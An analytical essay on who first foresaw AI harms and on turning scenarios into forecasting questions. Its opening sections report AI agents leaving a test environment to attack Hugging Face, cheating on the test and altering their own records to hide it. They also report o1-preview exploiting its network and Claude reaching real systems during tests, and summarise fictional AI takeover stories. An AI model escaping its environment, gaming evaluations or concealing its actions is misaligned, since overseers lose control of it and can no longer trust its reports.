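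Omohundro's description doesn't fit in other respects. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the rest, whereas Omohundro's chess player would do almost anything to keep running. Omohundro also gave no date or probability. The machines he described rewrite their own software to pursue a precisely defined goal, which is not how today's language models work.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes a small real example from 2024. In a hacking test of OpenAI's o1-preview model, the target program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found the service that controlled such programs, and used it to start the target. The model was on an isolated network, so it could not easily reach the outside world. OpenAI had therefore seen a model leave its intended test environment because it could not otherwise proceed with its task, nearly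 two years before the attack on Hugging Face.

More direct signs came later. According to OpenAI's technical report on the attack, agents were already using the same software to communicate in May 2026, and they caused an outage in it in early July. Like the flight training before the September 2001 attacks, these signs were useful only to someone who recognised what they meant.

There were break-ins before July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that in six of them, the earliest in April, Claude had got into the real systems of three organisations, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the connection open. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had warned plainly that a badly run test could itself cause harm. That warning fits this kind of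 accident better than Omohundro's theory, which does little to explain it.

Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) predates all of this research. In it, a student writes a program to break into computers, and the program spreads across the country's networks and becomes conscious. But the student intended the break-ins, so the novel lacks the most important feature of the 2026 case, that nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

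In Gwern's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a researcher starts a routine training run and goes out to a bar. Overnight, the AI works out that it could get far more reward by seizing control of the system that hands it out. It breaks into a badly written website that it was allowed to visit for training and copies itself there. Nobody outside the company knows the run exists, because the researcher kept it just below the size at which he would have had to report it.

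That last detail mattered. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, points out that American safety testing concentrates on models that companies are about to release, and that no policy would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the attack. An official who had read the story closely in 2022 might have asked who was monitoring models inside companies, but would also have had to ignore most of the plot, in which the AI steals hundreds of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency within days. The story is set in "20XX", so it doesn't indicate when such an attack might happen.

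*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes another such story. A company runs its model Sable overnight on hard mathematics problems, with about 13,000 lines of thought going at once, according to SuperSummary. Copies of Sable later break into the company's own systems to control what its next model will be like, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This story comes closest to the scale of the real incident, but it was published only ten months earlier. *AI 2027* had described an AI that might be able to survive outside its company, and dated it to January 2027.

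Forecasters had considered the danger too. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, a copy of a Metaculus question, covered any such case before 2033. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 95% in October 2024, and Manifold traders put it at 88% in April 2025. If the risk was the same every year, 95% implies a chance of about 30% a year and 47% by July 2026. That is a respectable forecast, and the only one of these warnings with a number. But the question included break-ins of any kind for any reason, and its background text did not mention tests.

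The score on a version with a shorter deadline depended heavily on the judge. On 9 December 2024, Metaculus asked whether it would happen before 2025, and forecasters gave it a 5% chance. The question resolved as No, for a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.005. If the judge had counted o1-preview's escape from a few months earlier, the same forecast would have scored 1.81, close to the worst possible.

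### Chatbots that feed delusions

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. It mostly turned people's statements back into questions, yet Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that even short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His warning was unusually early, and unusually well-founded because he was reporting what he had seen. It didn't cover the worst of the harm, since ELIZA's users didn't kill themselves or come to believe that they were prophets.

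In October 2020 the French health technology company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical assistant, and the model encouraged a pretend patient to kill himself. The first widely reported death linked to a chatbot came two and a half years later. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard suggested in a medical journal that chatbots could set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. Newspapers began reporting such cases regularly in 2025.

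Fiction and scenarios are looser matches. The machine in Leinster's 1946 story gives dangerous advice, but to people who want to harm others. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario describes lonely users who believe their chatbots are conscious, but barely suggests that this would harm them. The big AI forecasting projects did not cover the subject.

### Hackers and impostors

The hackers in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) use a Chinese program that works its way through a company's defences mostly by itself. The August 2016 West Point workshop came closer to describing the 2025 campaign. It predicted that by 2026 states, as well as criminals, would use AI to find and exploit weaknesses.

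That same month, DARPA held a contest in Las Vegas in which seven computers found flaws in one another's software and exploited them without human help. Twenty-six experts argued in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) that attackers had always had to choose between a few careful attacks and many crude ones, and that AI would let them carry out many careful ones. The experts were looking about five years ahead, and the campaign against 30 organisations came later than that.

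Forecasters also expected AI agents to do serious harm sooner than they apparently did. Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) asked when someone would first use an AI agent to do significant harm in the real world. The median answer from 43 forecasters was 5 May 2024, and they gave a 25% chance that it would happen after 13 January 2025. If the first clear cases were those that Anthropic reported in the second half of 2025, the median was more than a year too early. Forecasters have usually underestimated AI's test scores, but here they overestimated how quickly criminals and spies would use agents. One question with 43 forecasters is too little evidence to show a general tendency.

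Technical experts have their best record on cloned voices. In 2017 the Canadian company Lyrebird released samples from software that could copy a voice from a minute of speech, and warned on its website that people could use it for fraud. The 2018 report gave the same warning about voices and added that software might one day impersonate people on video calls. The British energy firm lost its money about a year later, and Arup lost much more in 2024.

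Fiction had described the same trick long before, though used for murder rather than theft. In *The Terminator* (1984), a machine imitates the voice of the heroine's mother on the telephone to find out where the heroine is hiding. The West Point workshop's closest story was about false evidence of a wife's infidelity.

### Who was first

The table gives the earliest descriptions mentioned above, with closer ones where they exist. Older examples probably exist for some of the harms.

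| Harm | Fiction | Scenario exercise or written scenario | Technical or expert work | Forecasting question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break out of a test (2026) | 1977, loose; 2022, close | 2025, fairly close; dated 2027 | 2008, fairly close; small real case in 2024 | 95% before 2033, given in 2024 |
| Chatbots linked to delusions and suicide (from 2023) | 1946, loose | 2021, loose | 1976, fairly close; 2020, close | Absent from the five AI projects |
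| State-linked hackers use AI agents (2025) | 1984, loose | 2016, fairly close; dated 2026 | 2016, working demonstration; 2018, fairly close | Median of May 2024, given in 2023 |
| Fraud by cloned voice or face (from 2019) | 1984, loose | 2016, loose | 2017, close | 2026, after the event |

If loose matches count, fiction came first in every row. If only close matches count, technical work came first on chatbots and cloned voices, and the West Point workshop came first on state hackers, though only by a year and a half. The break-out could be credited to Omohundro, who was earlier, or to Gwern, whose story was the first of these to set the break-in inside an AI company's own training run and give the pursuit of reward as the motive. Technical research therefore came first on two of the four harms, or three if Omohundro's work counts as a close match, and forecasting came first on none.

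Forecasters can hardly be the first to describe a harm, since their questions start from dangers that somebody has already named. But only the forecasters in the table said how likely any of the harms was.

Technical warnings tended to be specific because the people giving them had a working system in front of them. Nabla's staff only had to question GPT-3 to discover that it could encourage suicide. But such warnings come late. Lyrebird's warning preceded voice fraud by about two years, compared with 35 for *The Terminator*. Two years is enough for a bank to change how it confirms payments but probably not enough to pass a law.

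The three categories also overlap, so it would be misleading to treat them as separate groups competing to be first. Gwern based his story on machine learning research. The 2018 report, which grew out of a two-day workshop, illustrated its experts' warnings with short fictional scenes. One of those experts, Shahar Avin, later helped design the role-playing game Intelligence Rising.

### Claims of foresight after the attack

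Toner, who once sat on OpenAI's board, wrote two weeks after the attack that AI developers had expected an incident like it "for a long time". The article cites no earlier document in which anyone said so, though the claim may well be true. The 2018 report, which Toner co-wrote, is not such a document because it is about people misusing AI.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario "the industry has been forecasting". When the company published this on 16 July, it didn't know whose AI was responsible and assumed that somebody had sent it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack while cheating on a test. The scenario fits both a hostile hacker and a runaway test, so it is too broad to deserve much credit for predicting either.

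*How prescient was the early AI safety community?* is more systematic. After the attack, its author asked an AI model to grade four texts about AI risk from before 2015, including Omohundro's. Two of them, by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, were graded as mostly right about the problem and mostly wrong about the technology. That seems a fair description of Omohundro's text as well. But the author chose the texts after the outcome was known, had taken part in one of them, and did not check the grades.

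*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) shows more clearly how much the early descriptions left out. Cotra has studied AI risk for years and was one of the three investigators, yet began the inquiry with five wrong beliefs about an attack that had already happened. For example, Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were stealing answers. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, and were tampering with their own records to try to hide that they had cheated. If a specialist could be so wrong about the main facts after the event, nobody should expect a talk from 2008 to contain them. It also means that anyone who compared an old story with the first news reports was using a partly false account.

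### Why the largest body of text tends to win

A search for the earliest description favours whichever source has produced the most text over the longest time. If researchers had written 5,000 papers about the dangers of AI, each with a 0.05% chance of closely describing a particular harm, the chance that at least one did so would be 92%. If forecasters had written only 100 questions, each with a 0.5% chance, the figure would be 39%. The papers would usually get the credit, even though each question was ten times as likely to describe the harm.

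Novelists have also had more time to describe AI harms first. They have been writing about dangerous machines for more than a century, while Metaculus has existed only since 2015. People search for works they already remember, and they remember *The Terminator* better than a conference paper or the minutes of a workshop.

Four cases are far too few to say how often any source comes first. If technical research described two of the four harms first, and these were a random sample, its true share of first descriptions could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Even if it came first on all four, its true share could plausibly be as low as 40%. The sample also isn't random, because all four harms are famous and two involve hacking, where computer scientists have an obvious advantage.

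The search also can't measure precision, because it begins with dangers that came true. It would miss the AI propaganda that fell short of predictions, or a scene from the 2018 report in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister.

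## Turning scenarios into forecasting questions

Forecasters need someone to name a danger before they can estimate its probability, and scenario writers rarely give probabilities. An obvious remedy is to turn the scenarios into questions for forecasters. This helps only if knowing the probability of a yes-or-no event is useful when the event might be a catastrophe, which some critics of forecasting tournaments doubt.

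### Probability and the size of a disaster

The best-known of these critics is Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*. His paper *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) describes a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. This is consistent if the fall would be much larger than the rise. With a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, a bet on a fall gains 2.3% on average. Someone who knew only that a rise was likely would have made the wrong bet.

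Disasters pose the same problem because their sizes vary so much. A war can kill 200 people or a million. Taleb focuses on "fat-tailed" distributions, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total harm. In a common type, the Pareto distribution, events above a threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold, and a smaller α means more extreme events. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 1% chance to a pandemic that kills more than a million people.

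- If α is 3, such a pandemic kills 1.5 million people on average, and the expected death toll is 15,000.
- If α is 1.15, it kills 7.7 million on average, and the expected toll is 77,000.
- If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

The forecast of 1% would get the same Brier score in all three cases.

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) puts the tail exponent α for pandemics below 1. The true average is finite because the world's population is limited, but it still depends mostly on the very worst cases. Taleb and his colleagues called the use of tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade" and recommended studying the extremes directly, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes for the highest seas they can expect. For harms that multiply and threaten whole societies, such as contagious diseases, they want evidence of safety rather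 than evidence of danger. A self-copying AI might belong in this category, but a faked video call would not.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied in 2022 that nobody had designed the tournaments to measure catastrophes. The organisers wanted to improve intelligence analysts' judgments, so they asked questions that would settle quickly. The reply illustrates the difference between the two programmes with rough, hypothetical figures:

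| Real threats caught | Harmless cases that set off an alarm (superforecasters) | Harmless cases that set off an alarm (ordinary forecasters) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Tetlock's programme aims to reduce the false alarms in each row, while Taleb's accepts those in the bottom row to avoid a ruinous miss. Avoiding misses this way produces many false alarms when real threats are rare. If 10 of 1,000 candidate threats are real, superforecasters who catch five of them also raise about 158 false alarms. If they caught nearly all ten, they would raise about 891.

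Tetlock and colleagues also argue that nobody can avoid probabilities altogether. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo accept that some warnings are frivolous. But anyone who acts on a story about a virus and dismisses one about a particle accelerator causing a global disaster has judged the first more likely.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) denied in *The Probability Conflation* that the two programmes complement each other. They asked whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had offered a more favourable example, an American president whose estimate of the chance of a 2020 pandemic rises from 1% to 10% after briefings in the autumn of 2019.

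Taleb is right that a probability alone doesn't give the expected harm. But his alternative needs a record of past extremes from which to estimate the tail exponent α. Historians can supply that record for wars and pandemics, but not for attacks by AI agents, so a novel threat is a problem for both programmes.

### When a precaution pays

The value of a better estimate depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1/200, or 0.5%. Revising an official's estimate from 15% to 17% would not change the decision, but revising it from 0.3% to 0.7% would make the precaution worth buying.

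The threshold rises to 1% if the precaution works only half the time. It falls to roughly 0.07% if $200 million is the smallest possible loss and α is 1.15, because the average loss is then about $1.5 billion. Officials can therefore answer much of Taleb's objection by asking how bad the event might be as well as how likely it is.

Forecasters' accuracy is hardest to verify at such low probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.25% to each of 100 independent dangers and another gives 1%, and they recommend opposite decisions as a result. The chance that none of the dangers occurs is 78% if the lower figure is correct and 37% if the higher one is. A clean record over 100 questions would only about double the odds that the lower figure, rather than the higher, is correct. Tetlock and colleagues concede that it may take centuries to learn who is well calibrated about such events. They also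 expect the benefit of training and selecting forecasters to shrink towards zero as events get rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

### Forecasts that looked 25 years ahead

Some long-range forecasts have done well. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether national borders would change. There were only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and most spent about an hour on the nuclear questions.

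Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast more accurately than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.07 compared with 0.11, on a 0-to-2 scale where lower is better. When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, while non-specialists were wrong 45% of the time. Over 10 and 25 years, specialists also beat the simple rules of always predicting no change and always answering with the base rate. Beating the base-rate rule is impressive because the base rates came from what happened later, which nobody could have known at the time.

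On borders, expertise made no difference. Specialists scored 0.19 and non-specialists 0.18.

There are several reasons not to expect similar success with novel threats. Tetlock could list the countries most likely to build a bomb because their reactors and weapons programmes were publicly known. He also chose subjects that change slowly, and he and his colleagues describe the study as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding anything below about 5% to zero, and they answered zero 65% of the time. A 0.1% danger and a 4% danger are both recorded as zero on that scale, although the precaution in the earlier example is worth its cost only against the 4% danger.

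The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Proliferation specialists gave 5% and others gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists got better scores. If one had happened by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, at 1.70 against 1.46. According to the study, the best forecasters will therefore look bad after a sudden catastrophe whenever they had thought it less likely than everyone else did.

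Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions because it penalizes overconfidence much more than Brier scoring does. If a catastrophe happens, forecasters who gave it a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance get nearly the same Brier score, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2.

### From story to question and back

If long-range forecasts are mostly unreliable, one solution is to ask about the near future and choose questions that give clues about the distant one. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, proposed a way to do this that begins with scenarios:

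1. **Write several contrasting scenarios.** Their example is a RAND study that imagined China in 2050 as triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding.
2. **Find early signs.** These should be likely in one scenario and unlikely in the others.
3. **Turn each sign into a dated question.** A clairvoyant should be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails this test, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.
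4. **Forecast.** Forecasters answer the whole group of questions and update their probabilities as news comes in.
5. **Revise.** The answers make some scenarios more likely and others less so. Planners then rewrite the scenarios and choose new questions.

The signs resemble threatcasting's "flags", but forecasts let officials act before a flag occurs. If good forecasters raise their estimate of the chance that China will seize a particular island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can react immediately. Precise wording also makes it harder for planners who are attached to a story to interpret too many events as signs of it.

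Choosing good signs is difficult. One proposed sign of a triumphant China was economic growth above 10% in 2023. Growth was actually about 5%, but China could still dominate the world in 2050. A "no" was likely in all four scenarios, so it did little to distinguish between them.

Georgetown University tried a version of the method in a project called Foretell. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, describe three scenarios for 2025:

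- **Tense Economic-Security Balance:** AI booms while relations between the United States and China get worse.
- **Virtually Integrated:** AI booms and relations improve.
- **Domestic & Securitized:** AI declines and relations get worse.

The team left out a fourth combination, in which AI declines and relations improve, because experts thought it unlikely. It broke each scenario into trends, such as rising tension with China, and found statistics to measure them. About 1,000 people, mostly graduate students, had registered to forecast these statistics. The team compared the forecasts with projections from past data. For example, the crowd expected trade between the two countries to be $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the projection. The team divided that gap by the projection's margin of uncertainty, $156 billion, to get a "trend departure" of 0.9 towards greater tension.

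Relations did get worse, but trade in goods rose to more than $650 billion in 2021. The old trend had predicted trade much better than the crowd did, and trade turned out to be a poor measure of tension.

Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely, and leaned mildly towards the one in which AI booms. That was a fair description of 2025, but the conclusion depended on judgment as well as arithmetic. If the team had averaged the trends for each scenario, Virtually Integrated would have come first with 0.9, ahead of Tense Economic-Security Balance with 0.3 and Domestic & Securitized with −0.9, because a pandemic surge in remote jobs for software engineers would have outweighed everything else. The team had warned against this second round of averaging until it had more data.

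### Asking experts what would change their minds

The best measurement of a benefit comes from the 75 questions about AI risk that the Forecasting Research Institute produced using conditional trees. Each expert sketched a path to human extinction caused by AI, without writing a full story, and named events along the path that would change their estimate of the risk.

McCaslin and colleagues then asked eight superforecasters how likely some of the events were, and how much each event would change their estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100. A question is informative by this measure if its answer could change a forecaster's mind and isn't already obvious. Among questions due to be resolved by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large about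 one time in 40.

The most informative question due by 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. If this happened, the superforecasters would, on average, raise their estimates of extinction risk about 13-fold. Concrete harms from AI were the subject of 20% of the questions from the interviews, compared with 7% on the forecasting sites, so the method partly fills the gap that the big forecasting projects left.

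The ninefold gain is less reliable than it sounds. The same eight people had helped select the best interview questions in an earlier round, while the researchers chose the rival questions for their popularity. A single enthusiastic forecaster could also move a question to the top of the ranking. Most importantly, the study measured how much people expected to learn from an answer. It could not show that the events are signs of extinction, or that anyone using the questions would spot a threat sooner.

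The work was also slow, lasting from May 2022 to October 2023. It involved 24 interviews of about an hour each, followed by a long process of drafting and reviewing the questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and only one or two questions from each.

### Questions from AI 2027

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, had already combined a story with numerical forecasts, but a long story is hard to revise. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but the plot stayed in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

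Forecasting sites soon turned parts of the AI 2027 scenario into separate questions. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a series of Metaculus questions about its main milestones, written with help from the people who wrote the scenario. On the play-money site Manifold, traders lowered the probability that China would nationalise its AI research from 13% in October 2025 to 9% by March 2026, so anyone following the odds had months of notice that this part of the scenario probably would not happen.

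Three more questions show how the conversion works. In one stretch of *AI 2027*, an American company trains a much larger model, AI takes over the work of its programmers, and Chinese spies steal the model. A planner in December 2026 might write:

1. By 31 December 2027, will the research group Epoch AI estimate that any model took at least 10²⁸ calculations to train?
2. By the same date, will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI report that at least half of its code changes in some month had no human contribution?
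3. By the same date, will a government or an AI company confirm that a foreign state stole the weights of an unreleased model? (Weights are the learned numbers that a model consists of.)

Existing questions helped with the wording. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* sets a threshold of 10²⁷ calculations and a deadline of 1 June 2027. The second question avoids a problem with Manifold's *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans*. That market's creator had to explain after trading began that AI must be able to replace any developer in all technical work except AI research, which is a far higher bar than winning programming contests. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* includes a question on whether anyone will steal or leak a leading company's weights before 2030. That could happen through an employee's carelessness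 rather than espionage, so the third question counts only theft by a state.

The planner also needs rival scenarios. In "Plateau", models keep growing but still need close supervision. In "Clampdown", governments restrict training after an accident. The probabilities below are invented:

| | AI 2027 | Plateau | Clampdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of a larger model | 80% | 70% | 10% |
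| Chance of automated coding | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a confirmed theft | 30% | 10% | 10% |

If the larger model appears, the chance of the *AI 2027* scenario rises only from 20% to 27%, because Plateau also predicts larger models. If coding is also automatic by the deadline, the chance rises to 59%. This is the largest change of the three, so the coding question is the most useful one to track. If, in addition, nobody has confirmed a theft, the chance falls to 53%. These figures treat the three answers as independent within each scenario.

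Forecasts can help before any of the answers are known. The table implies a 32% chance of automated coding. If good forecasters put it at 60%, a planner who trusts them should immediately raise the probability of the *AI 2027* scenario from 20% to about 32%.

The arithmetic assumes that one of the three scenarios is true, which is a serious weakness when looking for novel threats. But a combination of answers that is unlikely in every scenario can show that one is missing. For example, a confirmed theft without a larger model would have a chance of 9% or less in each scenario, so if it happened, the planner should consider writing a fourth.

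Some dangers are also hard to turn into questions. Governments may keep a theft secret, for instance, so a "no" on the third question wouldn't prove that the weights were safe. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" to judge questions without a clear source. Such a council could have ruled on harm from chatbots before any agency counted it, though forecasters would have to predict the council's opinions as well as the facts.

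### Language models as question writers

Language models could greatly reduce the work of writing and forecasting these questions. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a 13-stage system that uses them to generate questions from a research paper, criticise and filter the questions, and estimate the probabilities. Research papers are a promising source of questions because technical researchers gave early and specific warnings of several AI harms. A system like this could have used the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI to generate a question about when criminals would first use a faked video call to steal $10 million. However, Hillebrandt is describing their own system, and a working pipeline isn't evidence that its questions cover new threats.

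The quality of the questions is a concern. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* describes a test in which four chatbots drafted questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about United Nations action, whose answers would have been easy to guess because Russia can veto any Security Council resolution. This flaw is real, although Good Judgment has an interest in finding such flaws because it sells forecasts made by people.

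Models can also answer questions about scenarios written by people. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advertises a tool that forecasts an outcome under each of several conditions. If the forecast barely changes from one condition to another, the condition probably doesn't matter to the outcome, and a planner can drop it from the list of signs to watch for.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by May 2026 general-purpose AI models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's combined human forecasts but were still well behind its professional forecasters. Software designed for forecasting added the equivalent of about nine months of progress. At that level of accuracy, a ministry could have AI monitor thousands of signs from hundreds of scenarios and assign its human forecasters to the few that matter most.

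Rare catastrophes may still be a weak point for forecasting bots. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results, cites a survey of bots from autumn 2025. Among the winners, the practice most closely linked to better results was capping how high or low a forecast could go. Caps protect a bot from serious mistakes on ordinary questions, but an official can't use a bot that never goes below 1% to judge whether the probability of a danger is above or below a threshold of 0.5%.
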